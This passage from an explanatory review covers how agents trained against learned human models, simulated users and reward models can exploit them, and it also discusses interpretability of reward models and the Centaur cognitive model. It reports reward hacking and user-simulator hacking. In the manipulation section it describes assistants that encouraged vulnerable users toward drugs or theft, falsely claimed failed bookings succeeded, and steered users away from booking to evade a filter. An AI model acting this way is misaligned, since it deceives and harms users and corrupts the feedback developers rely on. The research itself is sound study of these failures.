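4. Runs that have not separated earn the same reward at step t, and separated runs differ by at most 1 point. The expected rewards at step t therefore differ by at most tε.

Adding up all the steps gives

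difference in expected totals ≤ ε · (1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1)/2

With ε = 0.02, the totals can differ by at most 1.1 out of 10 points over 10 steps, and by at most 25.5 out of 50 over 50 steps. The maximum gap is about 23 times as large with only five times as many steps, because an early difference can affect every later step.

This is a version of the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that such bounds overcount, because two runs that have already separated can't separate again. The probability of separation by step t is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^t, which is less than tε after the first step. Their tighter bound gives 1.04 out of 10 points and 18.8 out of 50. They also show that no smaller bound can hold in general. In their worst case, a single mismatch leaves the agent in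 a state where it never earns anything again.

The bound limits the difference between one agent's scores with the model and with the person. According to Lobel and Parr, an agent trained on an imperfect model can fall short of the best possible agent by at most twice that bound, provided the model is also accurate in the states the best agent would reach.

### Where the model has to be accurate

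The bound requires the model to be accurate in the situations the trained agent gets into, not just in those on record. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) makes this explicit with a version of the lemma that averages the model's error over the states the agent visits while interacting with the model. In the corridor, the model's error is 0 in every recorded encounter but 0.35 in the only kind the speeding robot has.

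*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives another version of the bound with two parts, the model's error on the recorded behaviour and the difference between the agent's policy and the policy that produced the records. More recordings of the same kind reduce only the first part, while the second grows as training moves the agent away from the recorded behaviour.

Real gaps are usually much smaller than the bound. The worst case requires one unexpected action to ruin the rest of the interaction, but people can often recover. A customer who gives a postcode one message later than the model would have can still return the bottle. Hanabi, in which three mistakes wipe out the score, is closer to the worst case. The bound also uses the model's largest error in any state the agent reaches, and assumes that all the errors push the score in the same direction. Errors unrelated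 to the agent's choices would partly cancel out, because some would raise its simulated score and others would lower it. This is less likely for a trained agent, because training favours the errors that raise the score.

Errors in a judge add up more slowly than errors in a partner, because a wrong score does not change what happens next. If a judge's scores are off by at most 0.02 per step, the total over 50 steps is off by at most 1 point. But the errors may be much larger on the unusual answers an assistant produces after long training.

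### Agents that exploit an imitated partner

Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) argue in *Optimal Behavior Prior* that training an agent as the best response to a cloned player gives it an incentive to exploit the clone's biases by going into states that rarely occur when people play together. They tested clones in the cooking game with a simulated player, its settings partly fitted to human data, in place of real people. The simulated player played one game with a copy of itself in each of 40 kitchens, and half of these games served as training data. The clones' input was a full description of the kitchen, consisting of 910 numbers, instead of a much shorter hand-picked list like the one Carroll's team had used.

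In five new kitchens, a plain clone paired with a copy of itself never delivered a soup. A second clone started from the network of a self-trained agent, so it already knew how to cook before it learned from the recordings. It scored much closer to the simulated player, even though the two clones had almost the same prediction error. The plain clone had kept its error low mainly by giving too much probability to waiting, which the simulated player did in about 55 per cent of time steps.

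The researchers then trained agents with each clone and paired those agents with the simulated player. The agent trained with the plain clone did worse than a self-trained agent. Agents trained with the improved clones did best in almost all the kitchens, though sometimes by small margins. This is good evidence that prediction error can fail to distinguish a useful training partner from a useless one. The evidence that agents exploit clones is weaker, because a partner that mostly waits would be bad to train with even if the agent didn't exploit it.

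*LOGIGEN* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It compares agents trained with the same language model as the simulated user, at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. With the less random user, the agent's rewards rose faster and reached a higher level, but tests that included a different simulator, GPT-4.1, indicated that the agent had become worse at the tasks. The paper calls this user-simulator hacking, and suggests that the agent had learned to phrase questions so that they reliably drew favourable replies from that particular simulator. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes a similar risk with simulators that agree with an assistant's errors, since the assistant can then earn the user's approval without completing the task.

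*LOGIGEN* recommends making simulated users more varied, because a trick that works on one user is less likely to work on many. Phan and colleagues recommend judging a simulator partly by how well agents trained with it perform with other simulators. This can expose tricks that work on only one simulator.

Varying the simulated users also doesn't guarantee that an agent learns the skills it lacks. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained agents with weaker simulated users, because real users may not give an agent everything it needs. On a newer version of τ-bench, small agents trained this way did no better than others with weak users. Their scores dropped less when the user became weak, but only because they had scored lower with strong users. The paper concludes that agents need to learn to track what a task requires and what is still missing, and it trains this skill explicitly.

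Another remedy is to improve the model where the agent is likely to exploit it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that because the simulation lemma can't be tightened much further, progress has to come from changing how developers train simulators. It proposes a minimax objective, which minimises the worst-case error rather than the average error. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* instead trains the simulated user to behave more like real users. Both approaches require data on how people behave in the situations the agent creates.

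### Overoptimised reward models

A reward model can fail in a similar way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when developers keep raising an assistant's score on a reward model. Measuring this with people would have taken too many human judgements, so the researchers used a large reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on 90 per cent of the labels. They then optimised a language model's answers for a small model's score and treated the large model's score as the truth.

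One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one that the small model scores highest. The true improvement followed the formula

true gain = d · (α − β · d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original language model, which for this method equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on factors such as the size of the reward model and the amount of data. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, picking the best of 10 answers gives a true gain of 0.83, and picking the best of 150 gives the maximum, 1.00. Picking the best of 60,000 gives only 0.66, although the chosen answer's score on the small model keeps rising. The researchers chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with a slightly different formula.

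Random errors alone would not necessarily make the true score fall. If a reward model's score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher score would still mean a better answer on average, just not by as much as the score suggests. If noise and true quality varied equally, an answer scoring 2 points above average would on average be only 1 point better. Gao and colleagues conclude that some errors must be of another kind. A reward model may, for example, be systematically wrong about extreme answers, which would be consistent with the argument at the start of this section.

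The problem also affects methods that train an assistant directly on comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing the problem in reinforcement learning also fit these methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

### Penalties, averages and fresh comparisons

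In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model worked no better than stopping training early. At any given distance from the original model, the true score was the same with and without the penalty. The researchers warn that this result may depend on the training settings. They also note that distance is a crude measure, because a small but targeted change can change behaviour a lot.

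Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe distance depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their simplified setting, the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about any others.
2. The best of n such answers is on average no more than √(2 ln n) standard deviations better than a typical one.
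3. The comparisons therefore can't support a gain much above √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations, even if a developer makes perfect use of them.
4. An assistant at distance K from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, can gain at most √(2K).

The smaller of the two limits applies, so K should grow only as fast as the logarithm of M. When the number of comparisons doubles, K should increase by only about 0.7. The limit on the gain is 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by little more than a third.

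This setting leaves out the ability of real reward models to generalise from one answer to another. But in experiments with prompts that the reward models had not seen, the best achievable score still grew roughly with the square root of ln M. This relationship explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation when the comparisons had no random errors, and about 95 per cent or more when they did. For the smallest reward model, ln M without the square root fitted about equally well. Overoptimisation therefore still occurs with newer models, though here too a reward model, with 70 billion parameters, stood in for people. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

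Another remedy is to combine several reward models. If one mistakenly gives an answer a score of 9 while two others give it 4 and 5, using the average (6) or the lowest score (4) reduces the effect of the mistake. This helps only if the models make different mistakes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found that averaging reward models from successive rounds of training was not significantly better than using the latest one. Combining them worked better when the reward models were larger.

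Collecting fresh comparisons helped more. In each of four rounds, the current assistant wrote new pairs of answers, a large reward model labelled them in place of people, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new assistant. Fresh comparisons address the condition in the bound because they come from the situations the assistant has reached. After one round, the true score fell sharply and turned negative when the assistant moved too far from the original model, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at large distances.

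Using the comparisons from all the rounds worked better than using only the latest ones, and restarting the assistant from the original model each time was safest. When training instead continued from a badly overoptimised assistant, even a better reward model could not repair it. The gains began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. All the models in this study were small, with the assistant at 410 million parameters, so the number of rounds a current assistant would need is unknown. Each round would also require new human judgements, which reward models are mainly used to avoid.

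### People who respond to the agent

In the examples so far, the model was wrong but the person's behavior stayed the same. People may also change their behavior as they get used to an agent. If they learn that the corridor robot always stops, they may no longer bother to choose a side. A model trained on earlier camera records would then predict their behavior incorrectly, even though the records were accurate when they were made.

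In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas made a similar criticism of the models that governments used to choose policies. People make decisions partly in response to policy, so a pattern estimated under one policy may not hold under another. The classic example is the Phillips curve, a historical pattern in which unemployment was low when inflation was high. If a government accepts higher inflation in order to reduce unemployment, the pattern breaks down once people expect the higher inflation and take it into account when they agree wages and prices. Economists have long disagreed about how much the Lucas critique matters in practice, because the changes in behaviour may be small.

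Machine learning researchers call the general problem performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the example of an automated credit score that leads customers to change their finances just to get a better score, until the score no longer works. The original paper, *Performative Prediction* (2020), says that developers should judge a model by its performative risk, which is its average error on the data that arise when the model is in use:

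performative risk of θ = average error of θ on data drawn from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for how people behave once developers deploy the model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible performative risk. It is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its deployment would leave it unchanged.

Retraining on fresh data may not fix the problem, because it can settle on a stable model that is far from optimal, as *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) points out. The same can happen to an agent. Suppose that people keep taking the window side 70 per cent of the time while the robot always stops. Every new batch of records then confirms the model, and the robot continues to stop and earn 0.6 points. If it had kept to the wall side for a few weeks, people might have learned to expect this and taken the window side 95 per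 cent of the time, which would have earned it 0.9 points. Retraining on data from a robot that always stops would never reveal this. *Outside the Echo Chamber* recommends anticipating how people will respond to a model instead of retraining until the model stops changing.

To anticipate people's responses, developers need data on how people behave with different agents. Koster's team collected such data for the shared-resource game by having people play under many allocation rules. This is feasible for a game that lasts 40 rounds but much harder for an assistant that people use for years, because their habits and expectations may change too slowly for an experiment to track.

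### Manipulation learned from simulated feedback

If an agent's reward depends on people's reactions, training can also reward it for influencing those people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chat assistants on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the assistant talked with the users, and an algorithm then made it more likely to give replies like those rated highly and less likely to give replies like those rated poorly. Most experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and almost always behaved well at first.

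The assistant learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. It learned to encourage simulated users who strongly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, because these users rewarded encouragement. In another setting, where its ticket-booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. This kind of training also made Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters more harmful.

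Most real users would probably not reward encouragement to take drugs. The researchers therefore made only 2 per cent of the users in the therapy-like conversations susceptible, and gave them background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. Encouraging everyone would have earned poor ratings from 98 per cent of users, but encouraging only the susceptible ones won their approval without lowering the others' ratings. The result held even when the descriptions did not say outright that these users were gullible.

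Standard safety measures gave little protection. Safety examples did little to reduce the harm in the therapy-like conversations, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data, though they improved the assistant's results on safety tests. Tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training, and when 2 per cent of users were susceptible, they showed no difference from the original model. A penalty for moving away from the original model would probably also be a weak safeguard if it were averaged over all users. If the assistant's replies to 2 per cent of users were at a distance of 50 from the original model's and its other replies were unchanged, the average distance would be only 1.

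The researchers also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task it led the assistant to steer users away from booking instead of falsely claiming that it had booked the ticket. The filter missed this subtler tactic more often, and users would find it harder to detect.

These experiments involved no real users, and the researchers chose settings where they expected manipulation. They argue that the results still matter if even a small minority of people would give such ratings. They also cite Wen and co-authors, who found that training on human feedback can lead language models to mislead real raters about factual and coding questions.

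Making the simulated users more realistic would solve only part of the problem. If they approve of things that real people would reject, a more accurate simulator removes the reward for those things. But some real people may also approve of a false booking confirmation until they find out it is false. A perfectly accurate simulator would reproduce that approval, so training with it would still reward the lie. Avoiding this requires a reward that depends on something other than immediate approval, such as whether the user has a valid ticket.

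### Solving a simulator or using it as a proxy

Results from simulators are also easy to misread when researchers don't say what they are using the simulator for. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) separates two uses. One is to solve the simulator, which means looking for the best possible policy within it, such as the strongest way to play Go. The other is to use it as a proxy for deployment, to learn how well an algorithm would learn where it can't control its surroundings and its mistakes during learning have real consequences. Interaction with people is one of the paper's examples of deployment.

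| | Solving a simulator | Proxy for learning in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the environment | As many as are useful | One |
| Returning to an earlier state | Allowed | Not possible |
| Trying several outcomes of the same action | Allowed | Not possible |
| Usual measure of success | Best policy found | Reward earned while learning |

An algorithm can look good by one standard and poor by the other. In one of the paper's experiments, an algorithm called PQN learned a simple video game much more slowly with one copy of the game than with 128. In another, an agent reached a good policy but got worse as it kept learning. The decline is harmless if researchers can save the good policy, but not if the agent must keep learning while people use it. Researchers also commonly try many training settings and discard the failures, but in deployment each failure would affect real users.

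Vandergrift and colleagues deliberately leave out a third use, in which developers train an agent in a realistic simulator and then deploy it. Developers use most human stand-ins this way. Solving the simulator is then a legitimate first step, and the training methods in CollabLLM and in the experiment by Suh's team rely on being able to run several conversations from the same point. An assistant that kept learning from people after its release could not do this, because it could not return a real conversation to an earlier point and try other replies.

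Keeping the highest-scoring policy is riskier with a learned human model than with Go. The rules of Go are exact, so the policy that scores highest in the simulator is the best one found. With a human model, the highest score may come from the policy that exploits the model most. Williams and colleagues evaluated the version of each assistant with the highest simulated reward, because developers would normally choose that version. In experiments by Gao's team, the true score peaked while the reward model's score was still rising. A developer who watches only the simulated score can't tell when the true score has peaked, so choosing which version to release requires at least some judgements from people.

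## What it takes to interpret a learned human model

If developers could see what a human model has learned, they might correct some of its mistakes before an agent exploits them. Prediction scores can't show this, because two models can make the same forecasts for different reasons, as in the pension example. Interpreting a model of people involves three separate questions:

- What does the model compute?
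- What do the people compute?
- Do the two correspond?

### A readable model of an unreadable person

The Rescorla–Wagner rule, which generated the choices in the reversal test of Centaur, is among the easiest models to interpret. It keeps a running value for each slot machine. With the settings from that test, successive payouts of 1, 0 and 1 move a machine's value from 0.5 to 0.75, then 0.375, then 0.6875.

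Now suppose that a person keeps no running value. Instead, the person remembers every payout and averages them, with half the weight on the latest one, a quarter on the one before, and so on. Including a first guess of 0.5, the person's estimate is

0.5 · 1 + 0.25 · 0 + 0.125 · 1 + 0.125 · 0.5 = 0.6875

The two methods agree after any series of payouts, so the rule could predict this person's choices as well as any model could. We would know exactly what the model computes, but we would be wrong to conclude that the person computes the same thing.

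The difference can matter to an agent. Suppose it tells the person that the first payout was a display error and should have been 0. Someone who remembers the payouts can recalculate the average as 0.5625, but someone who has only a running value can't. We can't distinguish these two people by their choices in the ordinary game, but we can by their responses to a correction or a surprise memory test.

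### Splitting a reward model's activity into features

Each layer of a reward model turns a text into a long list of numbers. A single number is hard to interpret because it tends to respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a network that describes the whole list as a sum of a few patterns, or features, from a large collection:

1. It compares the list with every feature and gives each feature a strength.
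2. It keeps the K strongest features and sets the rest to zero.
3. It multiplies each remaining feature by its strength and adds up the results, which gives an approximate copy of the original list.
4. Training adjusts the features to make the squared difference between the copy and the original as small as possible.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and the features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For an activity of (3, 4), their strengths are 3, 4 and 5. If the autoencoder can keep only one feature, it keeps (0.6, 0.8), and 5 · (0.6, 0.8) gives back (3, 4) exactly, so the activity that looked like a mixture of two things is a single pattern. The limit on the number of features encourages patterns that each stand for one idea, but training doesn't guarantee this.

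Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model around this method, called SARM. They first trained an autoencoder on the activity halfway through a Llama 3 language model, using 50 million stretches of text. In the largest version, it turns 4,096 numbers into strengths for 65,536 features and keeps the 192 strongest. The researchers then removed all the later layers of the language model and calculated the reward directly from the features:

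reward = w₁ · z₁ + w₂ · z₂ + w₃ · z₃ + …

Here z is a feature's strength and w is its weight, which the model learned from about 80,000 comparisons. Any score therefore breaks down into at most 192 contributions. To interpret the features, the researchers collected texts that activated each one and had GPT-4o describe it.

| GPT-4o's description of the feature | Weight in the reward |
|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 |
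| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 |

The weights are reassuring only if the feature descriptions are accurate. One of the three sample texts for "ethical considerations" is a stock closing line that invites the user to ask further questions, so the feature may respond partly to courteous phrases that often appear in careful answers. If it does, an assistant could raise its score by adding such a line to every reply.

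To test a description, researchers could give it to someone who has not seen the sample texts and ask them to predict which new texts will activate the feature. Some of the new texts should give ethical advice without the stock phrases, and others should use the stock phrases without giving ethical advice. If the predictions are poor, the description is wrong.

In a different test, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of the feature most closely associated with safe answers by a constant. Scores rose for the preferred answers to safety questions and hardly changed for anything else, including the rejected answers to the same questions. The feature therefore does more than detect the topic. But changing its weight must change the score whenever the feature is active, so the test mainly shows where the feature is active. It doesn't show why people preferred those answers.

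SARM's accuracy is not evidence for the descriptions either. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, and 68.4 when the researchers replaced the trained autoencoder with random numbers. The trained features therefore helped, but the random version still did fairly well, probably because the layers below could adapt to it during training. Those layers also changed in SARM itself, so a feature may no longer mean what it meant in the original language model.

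### Scoring every one-word answer

A more direct way to examine a reward model is to give it a question and have it score every possible short answer. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) introduced this method. It was inspired by a programmer's argument that some mathematical functions have only about four billion possible inputs, few enough to test them all. The researchers limited answers to a single token, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already allows 10 billion two-token answers.

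They applied the method to ten leading reward models, including two that the same developer had trained on the same comparisons. Of those two, the one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest as answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined whether this was part of a wider pattern. They used psychologists' lists of words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and words about relationships, such as "friends" and "love". Across 27 wordings of the question, the Llama-based reward models ranked achievement words higher and relationship words lower than the Gemma-based models did, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Both groups had more relationship words than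 achievement words among their ten top answers, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama-based models and 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based ones.

A reward model might rank "success" highly only because it is a common answer to many questions. To check this, the researchers also asked for the worst thing ever, in another 27 wordings. If the rankings reflect values, the pattern should reverse. It reversed for words about achievement and relationships but not for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, so those last rankings may reflect something other than values.

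The difference was already present in the language models that developers had used to build the reward models. To compare two language models, Christian and colleagues gave each word the score

½ · (p + q) · (ln q − ln p)

where p is the word's probability as an answer in Gemma and q is its probability in Llama. If p is 0.05 and q is 0.50, the score is 0.63. If a meaningless fragment has a probability of one in a billion in Gemma and one in a million in Llama, the ratio is much larger but the score is only 0.000003, because neither model would ever give that answer. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens. "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

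### The same comparisons, different values

Developers' reward models differ in many ways, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, and used the same comparisons, training settings and Bradley–Terry loss for both. They saved each reward model every 1,000 training steps and scored the whole vocabulary with each saved version.

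When trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the two models differed most at the start, and the gap narrowed over the first four saved versions. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for words such as "families". But the rankings settled about a third of the way through training, and the gap never closed.

The researchers also varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, using a second dataset. The choice of dataset made little difference, but more data reduced the gap, and roughly 100,000 comparisons closed most of it. A third family of models, Qwen, still differed from both of the others after that much data. A pair of reward models from other developers still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method deliberately preserved more of the original language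 model.

Two reward models trained on the same comparisons should give the same answers if they represent only the people who made those comparisons. Their answers probably differ because comparisons of ordinary replies provide little evidence about whether freedom is better than love, so the answer depends on the existing tendencies of the language model each was built from. The experiment doesn't show which reward model is closer to the raters' views, because nobody asked the raters what the greatest thing ever is.

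The method finds every high-scoring one-token answer, but the conclusion about values could still be wrong. That conclusion would be in doubt if the differences disappeared in full-length answers, or if assistants trained with the two reward models behaved alike. The 2025 paper searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens and found similar patterns. The 2026 study did not train assistants with its reward models.

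### Describing the comparisons in plain language

Researchers can also try to explain the comparisons themselves. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) reverses Constitutional AI, which starts from written principles. It starts from people's verdicts and derives a list of principles that would explain them. The researchers evaluate the derived principles by having language models apply them as annotators. Anyone can read the list and look for unwanted biases, such as a preference for long answers.

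*From Weights to Words* (2026) explores how to turn what a preference model has inferred into ordinary language that people can edit. It cites *What's in my human feedback?* by Movva and co-authors, which presents a way to learn readable descriptions of preference data.

A principle is wrong, or at least useless, if an annotator who follows it can't predict new verdicts from the same raters. It also explains nothing if the annotator predicts them equally well without it, because the accuracy then comes from the annotator's own judgement. It is harder to tell apart two principles that agree on most pairs, such as "prefer the longer answer" and "prefer the more thorough answer". Only pairs in which the longer answer is less thorough can show which one the raters followed, and a dataset may contain few of them.

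An accurate description of the comparisons used to train a reward model may still leave out much of what the model has learned. The same description of training data would fit both Christian's Llama-based and Gemma-based models, yet the models rank love and freedom differently.

### Centaur and the brain

Models of decisions can be tested against brain scans as well as choices. Binz and colleagues used scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices in a version of the spaceship task, retold either as a story about magic carpets or in abstract terms. They gave Centaur the same task and recorded its internal activity before each choice and after each outcome. For each person and brain region, they fitted a formula that predicted brain activity from Centaur's activity, using two parts of the session to fit it and the remaining part to test it.

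Centaur's internal activity predicted the brain scans better than Llama's did at every layer compared, and much better than the internal values of a conventional psychological model. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, put the highest correlation between predicted and measured brain activity at about 0.37, which corresponds to about 14 per cent of the variation. Some of the remaining variation is measurement noise that no model could predict.

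In a second comparison, five people read 1,000 short sentences in a scanner. Centaur's correlation was 0.007 higher than Llama's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.0002 to 0.013. The difference was not statistically significant at any single layer. Binz and colleagues included this test mainly to check whether training on psychological experiments had damaged the match for ordinary language, and found that it had not.

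Centaur may match brain activity in the choice task simply because it predicts which key people will press. Its predictions were best in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and participants pressed the keys with their right hands. Any model that predicts the key presses should predict some of this activity, however it arrives at the prediction. *Not Even Wrong* similarly suggests that Centaur may match the brain better than Llama only because it predicts behaviour better, and adds that using a separate formula for each person and region makes the link between Centaur and the brain very indirect. Researchers could test the behavioural explanation by checking whether Centaur still predicts brain activity better than a model that knows only the key presses and rewards.

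Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show how easily a model can resemble the brain. They had general language models guess the activity of 14 brain regions during the task, and the guesses had correlations of 0.86 to 0.93 with real scans. But the instructions included an example of typical activity in those regions, and because some regions are always more active than others, a model could score well by repeating the example. The result shows that this kind of correlation is a weak test, but it does not show that the test by Binz's team was equally weak.

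The comparison of choice predictions has a similar problem. General language models given notes about the task predicted choices with an error of 0.54, close to Centaur's 0.51. The notes listed what each option would pay in the current trial. Without this information, the error rose to between 0.67 and 0.69, about the same as the 0.69 from guessing.

Da Pelo and colleagues also compared Centaur with standard theories of how people do the task, in which people update their estimates after each outcome, plan using the ships' usual destinations, and hold information in a limited memory. The researchers credit Centaur only with holding information. They argue that it can't update its estimates as people do because its parameters stay fixed during the task. But a model with fixed parameters can still keep a running estimate in its activations as it reads the record of past trials. Researchers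 would have to look inside Centaur to find out whether it does this. Binz and colleagues name sparse autoencoders as a promising tool for that.

### Improving a readable rule with Centaur

A model that nobody can read may still help people find a readable one. Binz and colleagues tried this with an experiment in which participants chose between two products. Four experts had rated each product as good or bad, and the experts' reliability was 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent. The original study had considered three strategies:

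- add up the ratings, weighted by the experts' reliability
- count the good ratings
- follow the most reliable expert who rates the products differently

The researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-R1 to explain the participants' choices. One of its suggestions was that people combined two of these strategies, counting the good ratings and following the most reliable expert if the products were tied. Written as a formula, this rule fitted the choices better than any of the original three strategies.

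The measure was the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2 · (number of fitted parameters) + 2 · (total negative log-likelihood)

Lower AIC values are better. Each extra parameter adds 2, so adding one is worthwhile only if it reduces the total error by more than 1. The new rule had an AIC of 181.7, and Centaur had 72.5. Centaur's AIC can't include a penalty for all its learned parameters, since its adapters alone have about 100 million. Its score is best read as a sign of how predictable the choices were.

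The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule predicted badly. These were worth examining because Centaur's success showed that they were not just noise. In all of them, the participant had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. In one example, the ratings were:

| | Expert 1 (90%) | Expert 2 (80%) | Expert 3 (70%) | Expert 4 (60%) |
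|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Product B | Bad | Good | Good | Good |

Product B has more good ratings, so the rule predicts B, but people chose A. The researchers therefore replaced the strict order of the two strategies with a mixture. Counting gives every good rating 1 point. Following the best expert is equivalent to giving good ratings 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 points, since one expert then always outweighs all the less reliable ones together. If σ is the share of the second strategy, the products score

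A: σ · 1.125 + (1 − σ) · 2

B: σ · 0.875 + (1 − σ) · 3

Product A wins if σ is above 0.8. With σ fitted to each participant, the AIC fell to 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's. The method usually requires a large dataset from the same experiment to train the reference model. This experiment had fewer than 100 participants, but Centaur was already available as a reference model.

The case study covers only one experiment, and Centaur's training data included other participants in that experiment. The researchers also found the new rule by examining some of the choices they then used to test it, so it needs a test on fresh data.

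Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine simple strategies instead of adding up weighted ratings. The choices can't establish this, because a mixture of two sets of weights is itself a set of weights. With σ at 0.9, for example, the rule gives good ratings 1, 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125 points. Someone who added up ratings with those weights would make the same choices as someone who mixed two strategies. The result is evidence against the particular weights in the original study, but not against weighted addition in general. The rule is fully readable, but we still don't know whether people think that way.

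### Theories found with simulated choices

Binz's team used Centaur to examine real people's choices. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues searched for theories using only choices that Centaur had simulated. Participants in their task also choose between two products, but each product has up to five ratings, which can take many values instead of just good or bad.

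The search began with two classic rules. Take-The-Best follows the most reliable rating that differs between the products, and Tallying picks the product that wins on more ratings. Each of 25 rounds had four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, designed two experiments in which the current pair of theories should make different predictions.
2. Centaur played 25 participants in each experiment, with about 96 choices per participant.
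3. Both theories produced their own simulated choices, and the language model judged which theory was closer to Centaur's.
4. The language model rewrote the losing theory, as a description in words and a short computer program.

In one of the final theories, people check ratings in order of reliability and stop if they find a large enough difference. Otherwise, they add up all the ratings, weighted by reliability. In the other theory, a small difference counts for less when the same choice includes a much larger one.

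The researchers then tested the theories on ten human experiments not used in the search. For each pair of products, they squared the difference between the predicted and actual shares of people who chose the second product. The last column gives the square root of the average of these squares, which is roughly how far off a typical prediction was.

| Theory | Mean squared error | Typical miss (percentage points) |
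|---|---|---|
| Stop at a large difference, otherwise add up | 0.021 | 14 |
| Compare with the largest difference | 0.034 | 18 |
| Take-The-Best | 0.110 | 33 |
| Tallying | 0.161 | 40 |
| Two theories found with human participants | 0.018 each | 13 |

The theories found with human participants had an advantage because they came from these same ten experiments, yet the search with Centaur did almost as well without any new human data. However, both classic rules ignore the size of the differences between ratings, which makes them weak competitors in this task. An ordinary weighted sum would have been a stronger one. The language model also encodes a great deal of psychology, so without a search that used a worse simulator, it is hard to tell how much of the success came from Centaur.

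Jagadish and colleagues argue that an imperfect simulator can be good enough because it only has to pick out the right theory. Suppose 70 per cent of people choose the second product, Centaur predicts 60 per cent, and two theories predict 75 and 30 per cent. The first theory is closer to both people and Centaur, so Centaur's error doesn't change which theory is chosen. But if the second theory predicts 58 per cent, it is closer than the first to Centaur but further from people, so the search would keep the wrong theory.

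The researchers therefore recommend switching to human participants once the theories make similar predictions, or once the experiments differ too much from Centaur's training data. Their own task suited Centaur because it closely resembled an experiment in the training data, gave participants no feedback, and made each choice independent of the others. Centaur's known failures in tasks where people must learn from feedback could not affect the results, so the success does not show that the method would work for a task such as the reversal game.

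### Whether a stand-in has to explain people

Critics of Centaur mostly accept that it predicts well, but object that prediction is not explanation. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) argue that the model has not faced severe tests and lacks basic limits of the human mind, such as a small short-term memory. They also say it is unclear what psychologists would learn from Centaur even if it did behave like a person under unusual conditions.

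*Not Even Wrong* adds that a theory has to rule something out. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as they get older. Centaur, according to the paper, could learn to reproduce data showing that pattern as readily as real data. If its predictions failed, nobody would know whether the problem was the training data, the network's design or one of its 70 billion parameters, so the failure would not refute any particular idea about the mind.

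One reply is that a simulated customer can be useful for training an assistant even if psychologists learn nothing about customers from it. *Not Even Wrong* itself recommends developing Centaur for practical predictions, in settings where errors do little damage or where conditions are stable and the model does not have to extrapolate.

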